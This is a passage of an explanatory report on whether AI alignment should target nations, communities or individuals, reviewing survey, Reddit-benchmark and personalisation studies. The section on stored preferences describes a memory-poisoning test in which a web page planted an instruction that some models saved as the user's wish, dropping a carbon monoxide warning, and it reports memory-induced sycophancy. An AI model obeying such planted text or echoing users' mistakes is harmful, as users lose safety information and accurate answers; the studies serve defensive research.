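The share of variation that nationality accounts for is the between-country variance divided by the total variance. For the hundred people who were asked about advice to carers, a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. In country A 70% said yes, compared with 30% in country B. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.04 lies between the countries and 0.21 within them, so nationality accounts for 16%.

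Real surveys give similar figures. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three international surveys, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Conformity was the main exception, so it is the best candidate for a value that belongs to national cultures.

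To see what a 20% share means, suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every country. Take two countries, one with an average a standard deviation above the mean of all national averages and the other a standard deviation below. A random person from the lower-scoring country will score higher than a random person from the other about 24% of the time. Guessing someone's score from their national average instead of the world average reduces the typical error by only about 11%.

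These shares are rough because careless survey answers add to the variation within countries, while differences in translation or in how people use rating scales can add to the variation between them. National averages still differ systematically. *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) compared 299 regions in 28 countries and found that regions of the same country overwhelmingly clustered together.

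The nation can be a useful unit even when the between-country share is small. In the carer example, nationality accounts for only 16% of the variation, yet giving each nation its own answer suits 70 people instead of 50, because the two majorities disagree. If 95% of one country and 55% of the other had said yes, the between-country share would have been slightly higher, at about 21%, but separate national answers would have suited no more people than a single answer. A developer should therefore look for questions on which national majorities disagree rather than rely on a general figure for how much cultures differ.

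### Do models match a country when told its name?

The easiest way to fit a model to a nation is to tell it which country to answer for. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) found that this brought the answers of OpenAI's newest models at the time closer to survey results for 71–81% of the countries and territories tested. Wu and Bodhwani warn against counting any such change in answers as success, since a model can exaggerate what is distinctive about the country it is given. They recommend including questions on which countries barely differ, to see whether the model's answers differ anyway.

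In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested directly for exaggeration. They had four open-weight models play 300 survey respondents for each country, using six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three. They measured how far each country's answers lay from the average of all the countries, and divided that by the same figure for real people. A score of 100% means the simulated differences between countries are as large as the real ones. Lower scores indicate flattening, and higher scores indicate caricature.

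| What the model was told about each respondent | Differences between countries, as a share of the real ones |
|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184–501% |
| The country and a profile expanded from a one-line description | 44–99% |
| Detailed attributes, including personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

When given only a country's name, every model produced caricature. When given detailed profiles, the models produced flattening, even though their answers were usually closest to each country's real ones on the standard measures of accuracy. Flattening barely affects those measures because the real differences between countries are small compared with the models' errors. On the values survey, giving all six countries the same answers, averaged from the real survey data, would have produced an error only 9.3% as large as the simulations' median error.

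The test was limited to English prompts and to models that were small by current standards. Chae and colleagues drew the detailed attributes without regard to country, which probably accounts for some of the flattening. Their score measures the size of differences, not their direction, so a model that swapped two countries' views could still get 100%. Even the scores near 100% are therefore weak evidence of a good match. A developer that wants a national standard would do better to use survey data from the country than to rely on a model's portrayal of it.

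### People whom a national standard fits badly

Even if a developer had perfect data, dissidents would still disagree with the state's rules, and often with majority opinion. China's rules bar a chatbot from helping someone argue for replacing the socialist system if the authorities regard that as incitement. A democracy that fitted its chatbots to average opinion would not ban dissidents' views, but its chatbots might never express them.

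National minorities have the same difficulty for longer, because they can't expect to become the majority. Kurds number in the tens of millions but are a minority in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, so other groups' views would outweigh theirs in all four national averages. A system could instead present the range of views within a country. Four of the 29 studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria tested how well a model covered the range of views in a whole population, but none measured this separately for different countries or social groups.

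Migrants raise the question of which nation counts. The United Nations estimated that 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024. If the daughter deciding about her father's care had moved from country A to country B, then under a national standard she could be advised to go away for the month because of where she was born, or to stay because of where she lives. Neither fact seems a good reason for the advice.

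Undemocratic governments are the most serious problem, because the case for national authority relies on elections and courts. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. For them, following the state's rules may mean following rules they had no part in making and can't safely oppose.

A developer also can't simply rely on public opinion in such countries. People may be afraid to give their opinions, and a model trained on their answers would then learn what they consider safe to say. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% when people instead reported only how many statements on a list they agreed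 with, which hid their answer to any single one.

### Limits without a full set of values

A defender of national authority can accept much of this but argue that a state may limit what a chatbot does without supplying all its values. The law where the daughter lives might require her to contribute to her father's care and forbid the chatbot to disclose his medical records. Like human rights, both rules would leave the decision about the month to her. This also solves most of the migrant's problem, since she is already subject to the law of the country she lives in, whatever its people think a good daughter would do. A developer could offer one general model in many countries and add each country's restrictions, which would fit the three-tier framework of Kirk and colleagues.

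China's measures contain rules of both kinds. Their provisions on privacy, discrimination and intellectual property restrict conduct that harms particular people, and many other countries have similar laws. The duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values goes further by prescribing the system's values.

However, a limit can shape a chatbot's answers much as a full set of values would. A ban on harming the nation's image can remove most of the critical answers a chatbot might give a student about the nation's history, even though it doesn't dictate what the chatbot says. The reply is therefore convincing only for limits that are narrow and public, that people can challenge in court, and that respect the rights people hold against their own state. If a government imposes other limits, a developer has to decide whether to comply or withdraw, and it can't use that government's rules to make the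 decision.

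## Should the unit be the community?

National rules can limit what a chatbot does but leave many questions open, and people often settle those by the standards of a smaller group. A congregation, a trade union or a carers' forum may have a firm view about duties to parents when the country has none. A developer that wants to follow such a view must first decide what counts as a community.

### Three definitions

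The most familiar definition of a community is a group of people who have joined something, such as a church, a union or a subreddit (a topic-based forum on Reddit). A developer can instead group people by demographic traits such as age, sex or education, whether or not they have met. Or it can group people who tend to choose the same answers in preference data.

These definitions can give different answers for the same person. Suppose most people in the daughter's congregation think she should stay with her father, most women of her age and education think she should take the month away, and most people whose past choices resemble hers favour a week. None of them is in error, because her congregation reflects whom she worships with, her demographic group reflects her circumstances, and her cluster reflects how she has answered other questions.

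Real data show similar mismatches. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped people into three clusters by how they had labelled tweets as sexist or not. In the English data, the clusters had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Each contained nearly equal numbers of men and women, even though the subject was sexism. Mohammadi and colleagues had earlier found that demographic traits explained about 8% of the variation in such labels. Knowing someone's traits would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing their label by only about 4%.

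Grouping people by membership also gives different results from grouping them by behaviour. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) grouped about 300,000 Reddit users in five ways, including by their most-used subreddit, by what they wrote and by whom they replied to. The other four groupings only partly matched the subreddit grouping, scoring between 0.32 and 0.59 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A developer that says it has aligned a model to "the community" could therefore mean different sets of people.

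Clusters should fit preference data best, since the developer finds them by looking for that fit. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that a cluster can predict choices well without matching any real social group. It might consist of people who like short answers. The number of clusters a dataset can support depends on how much data there is.

### Shared norms and shared data

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, call the community a "middle ground" between one standard for everyone and a separate standard for each person. They argue that one person rarely supplies enough data, but that a developer can combine data from a community's members without losing much because they share norms. If 500 members each compare 20 pairs of answers, the developer has 10,000 comparisons to learn from instead of 20.

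How much this helps depends on how much the members agree. In the earlier example of a hundred people, 19 of the 20 people in one of country A's communities wanted advice to put the carer first, as did 16 of the 30 in the other. Giving each community one answer would suit 95% of the first and 53% of the second. More data from the second would make the developer more certain of the 53% figure, but would hardly help it guess what any one member wanted.

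Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, make a case that doesn't depend on data. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though the opinions are their own. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They find this assumption in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what humanity would want on reflection. In their view, disagreements about religion or fairness often persist despite education and reflection, so AI developers should plan for them to continue.

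Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together despite moral disagreement because people share conventions and institutions. Drivers obey the same traffic laws without agreeing about ethics, and opposing parties can pass laws in the same parliament. On this view, good behaviour is whatever is appropriate in a particular setting. A risky joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers and wrong from a company's technical help desk. A system that has to be acceptable everywhere must suit the least forgiving setting, which Leibo and colleagues think is why chatbots are so bland.

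They propose that communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within wider social limits, and that these systems keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each have some authority, and the company that supplies the underlying model would maintain basic safety limits.

The help desk example supports fitting a system to a setting more than to a group of people, since a comedian who contacts the help desk also just wants a working computer. The proposal is weaker where communities affect one another. Leibo and colleagues accept that local norms affect outsiders, citing a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They reply to the charge of relativism that ways of managing conflict can be studied rigorously even though norms vary. That is reasonable, but a court still needs a standard for deciding whether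 the baker or the couple gives way.

Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that people will converge on questions of fact, because communities differ in what they count as good evidence. But if a community wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous, a chatbot that follows its standards of evidence could endanger children. They do distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, but someone outside the community may have to judge which kind a given dispute is.

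### Can models tell what a community prefers?

To test this, Lin and Wei built CommunityBench, a set of 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. For each community, GPT-4o summarised the 50 most popular posts into a profile of its values and outlook, and described the style of discussion in each thread. Lin and Wei used real comments as the possible answers to a post, choosing ones that differed in wording, emotional tone and popularity. They gave 17 models the same profiles and set them four tasks.

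| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Pick the answer the community preferred, from about four | 40% correct (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Rank the answers by their share of the community's support | 0.17 (Grok-4), where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match |
| Match a pattern of preferences to the right community | 84% correct (GPT-4o) |
| Write a reply in the community's manner | DeepSeek-R1 came first in paired comparisons |

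Guessing would score about 25% on the first task, and the weakest model scored 30%. Even a regular member could not always say which comment had drawn the most votes, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Still, 40% is too low for a developer to claim that a model can identify what a community wants.

Lin and Wei's leakage test casts doubt on the much higher 84%. They hid the community's preferences and showed the models only the text of the post and answers. Most models kept at least 85% of their accuracy, and GPT-4o kept 92%, so it would still have been right about 78% of the time. The models were mostly recognising communities from their topics and vocabulary, or perhaps from threads they had seen in training. Lin and Wei ran this test only on the community-matching task, so it doesn't undermine the 40%.

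A model can match a community's style without reliably matching its preferences. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the most convincing replies, according to a panel of three other models whose majority verdicts agreed closely with human judges, but it picked the community's preferred answer only 32% of the time. A chatbot could sound like a member of the daughter's congregation and still misjudge what the congregation would advise.

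Accuracy also fell sharply for communities with few subscribers. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because small groups with unusual norms would benefit most from their own standard but are the least able to supply the missing data. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) explains that most online communities lack the money, tools or institutional support to collect preference data, and that asking members about a sensitive subject can be unethical. The paper proposes learning instead from what a community accepts, engages with and leaves in place.

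Newer models may do better. *Handle with CARE* (2026) simulated the reactions of 207 subreddits and found that naming the community made the simulations match its real attitudes much more closely, particularly with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the study measured broad profiles, such as how positive each community was on average compared with others, so a model could match those and still choose the wrong answer to a particular question.

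Lin and Wei also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the communities' preferences and had it predict how individuals answered sociological surveys. It predicted their answers better than a model prompted with each person's demographic details. This suggests that community data contain useful information about individuals. It does not show that the community is the better unit, because Lin and Wei compared training with prompting and did not train a model on individuals' own past answers.

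### What Reddit votes measure

CommunityBench treats votes as evidence of what a community values. Reddit reports only a comment's score, upvotes minus downvotes, so 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes look the same as 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimate the number of upvotes $U_i$ for each comment $i$, add a small constant $\alpha_0$ to steady the estimate, and calculate the community's preference for it as

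$$p_i = \frac{\alpha_0 + U_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_0 + U_j)}$$

This doesn't account for how many people saw each comment. Suppose an early comment gets 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes, and a late one gets 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes. If we ignore the small constant, the formula gives the early comment 87% of the community's preference, although only 60% of the people who voted on it liked it, compared with 90% for the late one.

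People also vote for things other than values. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) analysed popular comments in 80 subreddits. 

That analysis found only two values, humour and being relatable, that at least three quarters of the communities shared in 2022. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of 100 subreddits, found that a post's wording affected how well a community received it, and that communities' written rules often differed from what won approval. A joke can therefore win more approval than sound advice even if nobody thinks jokes matter more.

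Votes may also reveal less about particular communities than they seem to. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and measured how often models ranked a highly rated comment above an ordinary one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The best prompted model did so 62% of the time. A single model trained on all 15 communities reached 73%, and separate models for each community averaged only 74%.

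The one-point gain suggests that much of what earns votes is common to all the communities. But each separate model was trained on about a fifteenth of the data and still did slightly better, so a community's votes carry some information specific to that community. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the communities may have changed since.

### When a forum and a chatbot give different advice

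The choice of unit would matter less if general chatbots already gave the advice that communities favour. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four low-cost models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit. One measure was the share of words about leaving or staying with a partner that were about leaving. This share was 58% for the forum and between 20% and 40% for the models.

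The models often flagged the same problems as the forum. All four classified the situation as harmful in 891 posts, yet their share of leaving words on these posts averaged 39%, against 64% for the forum. In one case, a woman's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model's reply included a question about whether she had tried talking openly about her feelings.

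The gap was widest where the forum was most united. On 153 posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving, 87% of top comments did, compared with 34% to 57% of the models' responses, depending on the model. Van Nuenen takes this as a sign that models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, probably because of safety training. The figures also fit the reading that the models are more cautious overall but respond proportionally about as much to clearer cases as the forum does. On these posts, the models' shares were 40% to 70% higher than usual, and the forum's was 50% higher.

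Van Nuenen does not present the forum as the correct standard. Its voters reward certainty, hear one side of the story and never find out whether their advice worked. They may also agree most readily when a post fits a familiar script. But a forum that has discussed thousands of controlling relationships has probably learned to spot warning signs. A chatbot could use that knowledge without deferring to the forum's preference for advising people to leave.

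### Answers that nobody was offered

A developer could avoid the problems with votes by asking people directly, but people can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. One group of users might want a reply that draws on their faith, and another might want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the developer cannot learn the first group's preference from the data, however many of its members take part.

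To see how common this is, they surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and personal freedom or security. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, and only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

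Developers usually sample candidate answers independently. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15% of sets of four included an answer with traditional values. In about 850 of every 1,000 comparisons, a developer would therefore learn nothing about whether people wanted such an answer. When they instead asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, 60% of sets included one with traditional values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

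Models trained on ordinary candidate answers barely moved towards the intended values, while those trained on varied candidates beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Prompting one model for varied answers was more useful than sampling 21 models independently. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged which answers reflected each value, so the results show that models can learn the values from varied candidates, but not whether users would like the trained models.

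Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can study how they disagree. Despite its name, the dataset does not draw its participants from particular communities. Its main lesson for communities is that those whose values differ from a model's defaults need varied candidate answers most, and that collecting more data in the usual way will not help them much.

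### Who belongs, and who speaks for the group?

Most people belong to several communities. The daughter may be a churchgoer, a nurse and a member of a carers' forum, and these groups may give her different advice. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar structure in language. Dialects and styles overlap, and they divide into ever smaller varieties, down to the speech of one person, so there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing.

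One reply is to combine a person's groups. In Lin and Wei's survey tests, a profile with all of someone's group identities predicted their answers better than any single identity did. Religion was especially useful for questions about citizenship, and social status for questions about the role of government. But a mixture chosen to fit the daughter is close to an individual standard that uses her communities as information about her.

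Overlap causes less trouble when a system works inside one community's space. A chatbot that answers questions on the carers' forum can follow the forum's rules, because people who post there have chosen to enter it. There is less reason for the daughter's personal assistant to follow those rules, because she also uses it for work and for church.

Someone also has to say what the community's standard is. On Reddit, that could be the moderators who write the rules, the members who vote, or the many who only read. Learning the standard from the posts a community leaves up favours the moderators, since they decide what to remove. The problem is easier for a union or a church, which may have elections or a governing body that could approve a chatbot's rules. Women in their fifties have neither, so a developer that claims to follow their values speaks for them without their approval.

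Even a legitimate decision can serve some members badly. A gay teenager in a conservative congregation might ask a chatbot whether something is wrong with him. If the chatbot follows the congregation's majority, he loses the protection a wider standard might have given him. Leibo and colleagues' wider social limits would help if they protect people from their own communities as well as from outsiders. A system could also present the range of views within the congregation, but Lin and Wei found that models were worse at estimating how opinion was divided than at picking the most popular answer.

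A system risks stereotyping whenever it infers something about a person from their group. Grieve and colleagues argue that models portray some groups badly partly because the training data includes too little of how those groups portray themselves, and they recommend adding more of the groups' own writing. This should improve how models portray the group, but it would not tell a chatbot whether a particular nurse agrees with other nurses.

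The user may not know that the system has assigned her to a group. *DAIQ* (2025) examines how models infer traits such as gender from the wording of a question, and warns that systems may store these guesses in profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of. The daughter could leave the forum in a few seconds, and she could leave her congregation, though she might lose friends. She cannot leave her age group or a cluster that she has never heard of.

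A developer could show her which groups it has placed her in and let her change them. That would solve much of the problem of leaving, although people might then choose different models according to their politics. She would also have the final say, because a community's values would guide the chatbot only for as long as she wanted them to.

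## Should the unit be the individual?

If the daughter decides which communities' values guide her chatbot, a developer could leave the communities out and fit the chatbot to her. Nobody would then have to settle who belongs to a group or who speaks for it. In the earlier example of a hundred people, individual answers suited people 80% of the time, compared with about 64% for community answers. But recent evidence casts doubt on two assumptions behind those figures, that the developer already knows what each person wants and that adapting an answer to someone doesn't make the rest of it worse.

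### The average user

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a pooled model learns to be direct with everyone. Someone who prefers caveats and is also in the minority on formality and detail gets a model that goes against their preferences in all three respects.

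A simple calculation supports her. Suppose 60% of people hold the majority preference on each point, and preferences on different points are unrelated. Then 22% of people are in the majority on all of three points, and only 0.6% on all of ten. A model that always followed the majority would match almost nobody on every point. Real preferences tend to be correlated, so the model would match more people than this calculation suggests. Many of the mismatches would also be trivial.

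Her claim that pooling fully satisfies no one is less convincing, because in her own example 60% of people get exactly what they want. Pooling produces a compromise only in some cases, such as the Borda count's choice of the week away. Where the pooled answer is the majority's choice, personalisation would help only the minority.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, add that developers already personalise pooled models to their annotators, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Five contractors supplied half of one OpenAI dataset, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of an Anthropic one. A developer could address this by recruiting more widely, as OpenAI later did. The complaint therefore supports the individual as the unit only if a broad sample would still leave many people badly served.

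For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, in late 2023 about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on subjects they considered important or controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale. Among Americans, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of coming first against three others, compared with 25% if the ranking were random.

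That doesn't mean 55% of people have unusual tastes, because one person may like different models on different subjects. Conversations that began with nearly the same question are better evidence that tastes differ. People disagreed about which answers were best even within groups that asked nearly the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. The models are long obsolete and the participants were all English-speaking online workers, but there is little reason to think newer models have made people's tastes more alike.

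### Style, knowledge and values

Kirk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of personalisation. A chatbot can adapt its style, for instance by giving the daughter short answers without jargon. It can remember facts about her, such as her father's recent fall and her two weeks of leave. It can also adapt its advice to her values, putting duty before comfort if she does.

Adapting style is the easiest to justify, because it seems to affect only the user, who can see the result and correct it. Remembering facts makes advice more useful without treating anyone's judgments as authoritative, though the user gives up some privacy and the facts may be wrong or out of date. Only adapting to values makes the individual the unit of alignment in the full sense. It respects the daughter's right to live by her own convictions, although they also affect her father.

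People disagree about whether they want a chatbot to adapt to their values. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely. A developer that takes individual preferences seriously would therefore have to let people opt out.

Kirk and colleagues also observe that many benefits of personalisation come with a matching risk. A more useful assistant may encourage over-reliance, and a more empathetic one may lead people to treat it as human. Users save effort on each request but spend some on giving feedback, which amounts to unpaid work. Adapting to underrepresented people could include them in a technology that has left them out, or could reduce them to a profile. For society, they expect higher productivity but greater polarisation. They propose letting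 users personalise only within limits set by law and by the provider.

### How an assistant adapts to its user

An assistant can adapt to someone without any retraining. The model stays the same for everyone, but the system adds text about the user to its context, the material the model reads before it answers. This typically involves four steps:

1. A model reads the user's conversations and writes short notes, such as "has an attached garage". Users can also dictate notes.
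2. The system stores the notes as a list or combines them into a written profile.
3. When a new request arrives, the system picks out the notes that seem relevant, often by comparing their meaning with that of the request.
4. The model reads those notes together with the request and writes its answer.

A system can also use past choices by finding earlier requests similar to the new one and showing the model which answers the user preferred. The model then works out the pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with three past choices and a small model in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. The model's predictions were little better than guesses, though larger models may do better.

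Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe other ways to store preferences, including lists of numbers and small sets of trained parameters for each user. In a simple numerical version, each user $u$ has a weight $p^u_d$ between −1 and 1 for every quality $d$ an answer might have. If $r_d(y)$ is how much of that quality answer $y$ has, the answer's score for that user is

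$$R^u(y) = \sum_d p^u_d \, r_d(y)$$

Suppose someone has a weight of 0.8 for brevity and 0.1 for warnings. A short answer with no warning, rated 1 for brevity and 0 for warnings, scores 0.8. A longer answer with a full warning, rated 0.3 for brevity and 1 for warnings, scores 0.34. The user may want the short answer when asking about a recipe, but not when asking about a petrol generator, where the weight on warnings should be much higher. Guan and colleagues note that most studies keep the weights the same in every context.

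The main assistants now offer personalisation to ordinary users. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. The first lets ChatGPT keep details that users ask it to remember, such as dietary preferences, and the second lets it draw on past chats. Someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion for lunch. Users can turn off both settings or only the second. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it, so OpenAI tells users to remove the information everywhere it appears.

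Claude's memory is on by default for free and paying individual users, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users choose whether it may save sensitive topics and see a notice when it does. It never stores government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude carries what it remembers into new conversations and that users can review and edit it. These products are mostly advertised as remembering facts and habits, but a system that reads someone's past chats can also pick up their values.

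### Do people prefer personalised answers?

Dong and colleagues point out that personalisation can improve predictions of a person's choices only up to the limit set by how consistent that person is, and a pooled model may already be close to that limit. In one dataset of summary judgments, the majority's choice matched each person's 81% to 87% of the time. They doubt that people are more than about 90% consistent, which would leave 3 to 9 percentage points to gain. The gains can be large where people disagree more. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and a separate reward model for that user learned preferences that the pooled model missed.

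The most direct test with real users is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. Some answers were written with notes about the person and some without. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the notes.

| When the model was to use the notes | Preferred the answer with notes | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
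|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

More personalisation made the answers less popular, and results varied by model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's personalised answers by 48% to 37% and GPT-5.2's by 44% to 35%, but rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 60% to 31%. How a model uses information about someone therefore seems to matter more than whether it has that information. The researchers chose requests on which the notes changed the answer substantially, so both the benefit and the harm of personalisation are probably smaller in everyday use.

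Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, looked for errors at each step of personalisation. Annotators rejected or doubted many more of a model's notes about users when the notes came from real conversations than when they came from the invented conversations researchers often use. The model inferred from one translation request that the user "is learning French", and from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. The models then judged 40% to 60% of notes relevant to a new request, while people judged about 20% relevant. Even when the models received only the notes people had chosen, annotators found 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones.

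The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so they may have missed some benefits. The early errors also look fixable. In a small trial, a second model checked each note and sent doubtful ones back for revision, which raised the share of notes that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. The researchers had less success training a model to judge whether a finished answer had used the notes well.

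This last problem affects much of the evidence for personalisation, because developers often measure it with AI judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when people had a clear preference, they chose the personalised answer 45% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model 81%. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that AI judges predicted users' satisfaction with personalised research reports no better than always guessing the more common verdict. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a set of personalised tasks, but LaMP does not ask users which answers they prefer.

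### What a stored preference can remove

As an example of a useful memory, Syracuse University's guide to Claude suggests that users tell it to remember that they prefer concise responses. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested how such a preference affects later answers. The study gave five inexpensive models 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three points that the user needed to know, and counted how often the models left out at least one of those points.

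| Model | With only facts about the user | With "prefers short, simple answers" added | After reading a web page with a planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 3% |

The web page contained an instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time. In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a petrol generator out of the rain. Given only the facts, Gemini began by warning against running it in the garage because of carbon monoxide, but when the planted preference was added, its whole answer was "Under an eave or awning."

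When the user had actually asked for short answers, 78% to 96% of the answers that left something out didn't say so. Someone who asks for short answers is probably thinking of requests like recipes, not warnings about carbon monoxide, so the model applied the preference to a question about generators that the user probably never meant it to cover. Short answers could still be safe, since Gemini also wrote a 23-word version that told the user to keep the generator 20 feet from the house.

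The preference for short answers also affected decisions about values. The models answered 20 questions that depended on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When they had only the facts, they almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the short-answer preference, Gemini did so 38% of the time and DeepSeek 33%. A model might tell a daughter who once asked for shorter answers to take the week away, without giving any reasons.

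The best remedy was to have the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, then write a short answer that included them. In a harder version of the test, this cut DeepSeek's rate of missing information from 47% to 19%. Telling the model not to omit important points cut the rate only to 31%. The remedy in effect uses a common standard for what the answer must contain and adapts how it is said to the individual.

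Cahyono did not show that anyone came to harm. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer was not an expert. When another model played the user, the omissions rarely made its plan worse, but it may have already known the missing facts.

Remembered beliefs cause a related problem. A model shifts its factual answers towards the user's stored opinions, which *PersistBench* (2026) calls memory-induced sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that memory systems raised the rate of sycophancy by up to 40% compared with showing the model the original conversation. The stored notes tended to keep a user's mistaken claim and lose the correction that followed. This fails the individual too, since few people want their chatbot to repeat their mistakes.

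### Six objections to personalisation

Gârbacea answers six objections, with mixed success. She responds to the claim that pooled models are good enough by arguing that satisfied users have nothing to compare them with. This is a fair criticism of satisfaction surveys, but it doesn't establish how much personalisation helps. When researchers gave 87 people a comparison, the personalised answers did not clearly do better.

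Her reply on cost largely succeeds. One processor can serve thousands of users who each have a small set of personal parameters, and stored notes need no separate parameters. It is harder to say whether one person supplies enough data, which depends on how much a system can learn from other people's data.

Critics also worry that personalisation would destroy shared standards. She replies that a system can adapt its style while keeping common rules on safety and accuracy, which shows that the two are compatible in principle. But personalisation makes it harder to check whether a system follows those rules. In Cahyono's study, DeepSeek omitted less than GLM when it had only facts about the user, but far more after reading the planted preference. An auditor who tested both with new accounts would have ranked them in the wrong order.

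Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is her weakest. She says that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation. Doing so may be unfair, but a uniform system has no information about which argument will work on a particular lonely or anxious person. Her proposal to let users inspect, correct and delete their profiles is a better answer, although it protects only those who use these controls.

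Some critics say that preferences are too unstable to learn. She replies that some, such as preferences about style, are fairly stable, and that systems should treat the others differently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. People who departed from their usual answer one time in five, as in the earlier example, would agree with themselves at the same rate, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when the preference was strong and only 59% when it was slight. Her reply therefore works for strong preferences, but a system that learns from slight ones will also learn a good deal of noise.

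Finally, she denies that personalisation competes with improving a model's basic abilities, but Dong and colleagues found that it can. They took a reward model that had learned to judge safety and reasoning and retrained it on the choices of one simulated user. Its scores on both fell by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". In one of the two datasets where this happened, the simulated users differed only in style, expertise and how much information they wanted. None of these users had asked for anything unsafe, so the retraining probably erased some of what the model had learned. Stored notes avoid this loss because they leave the model unchanged.

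### When companies compete for users

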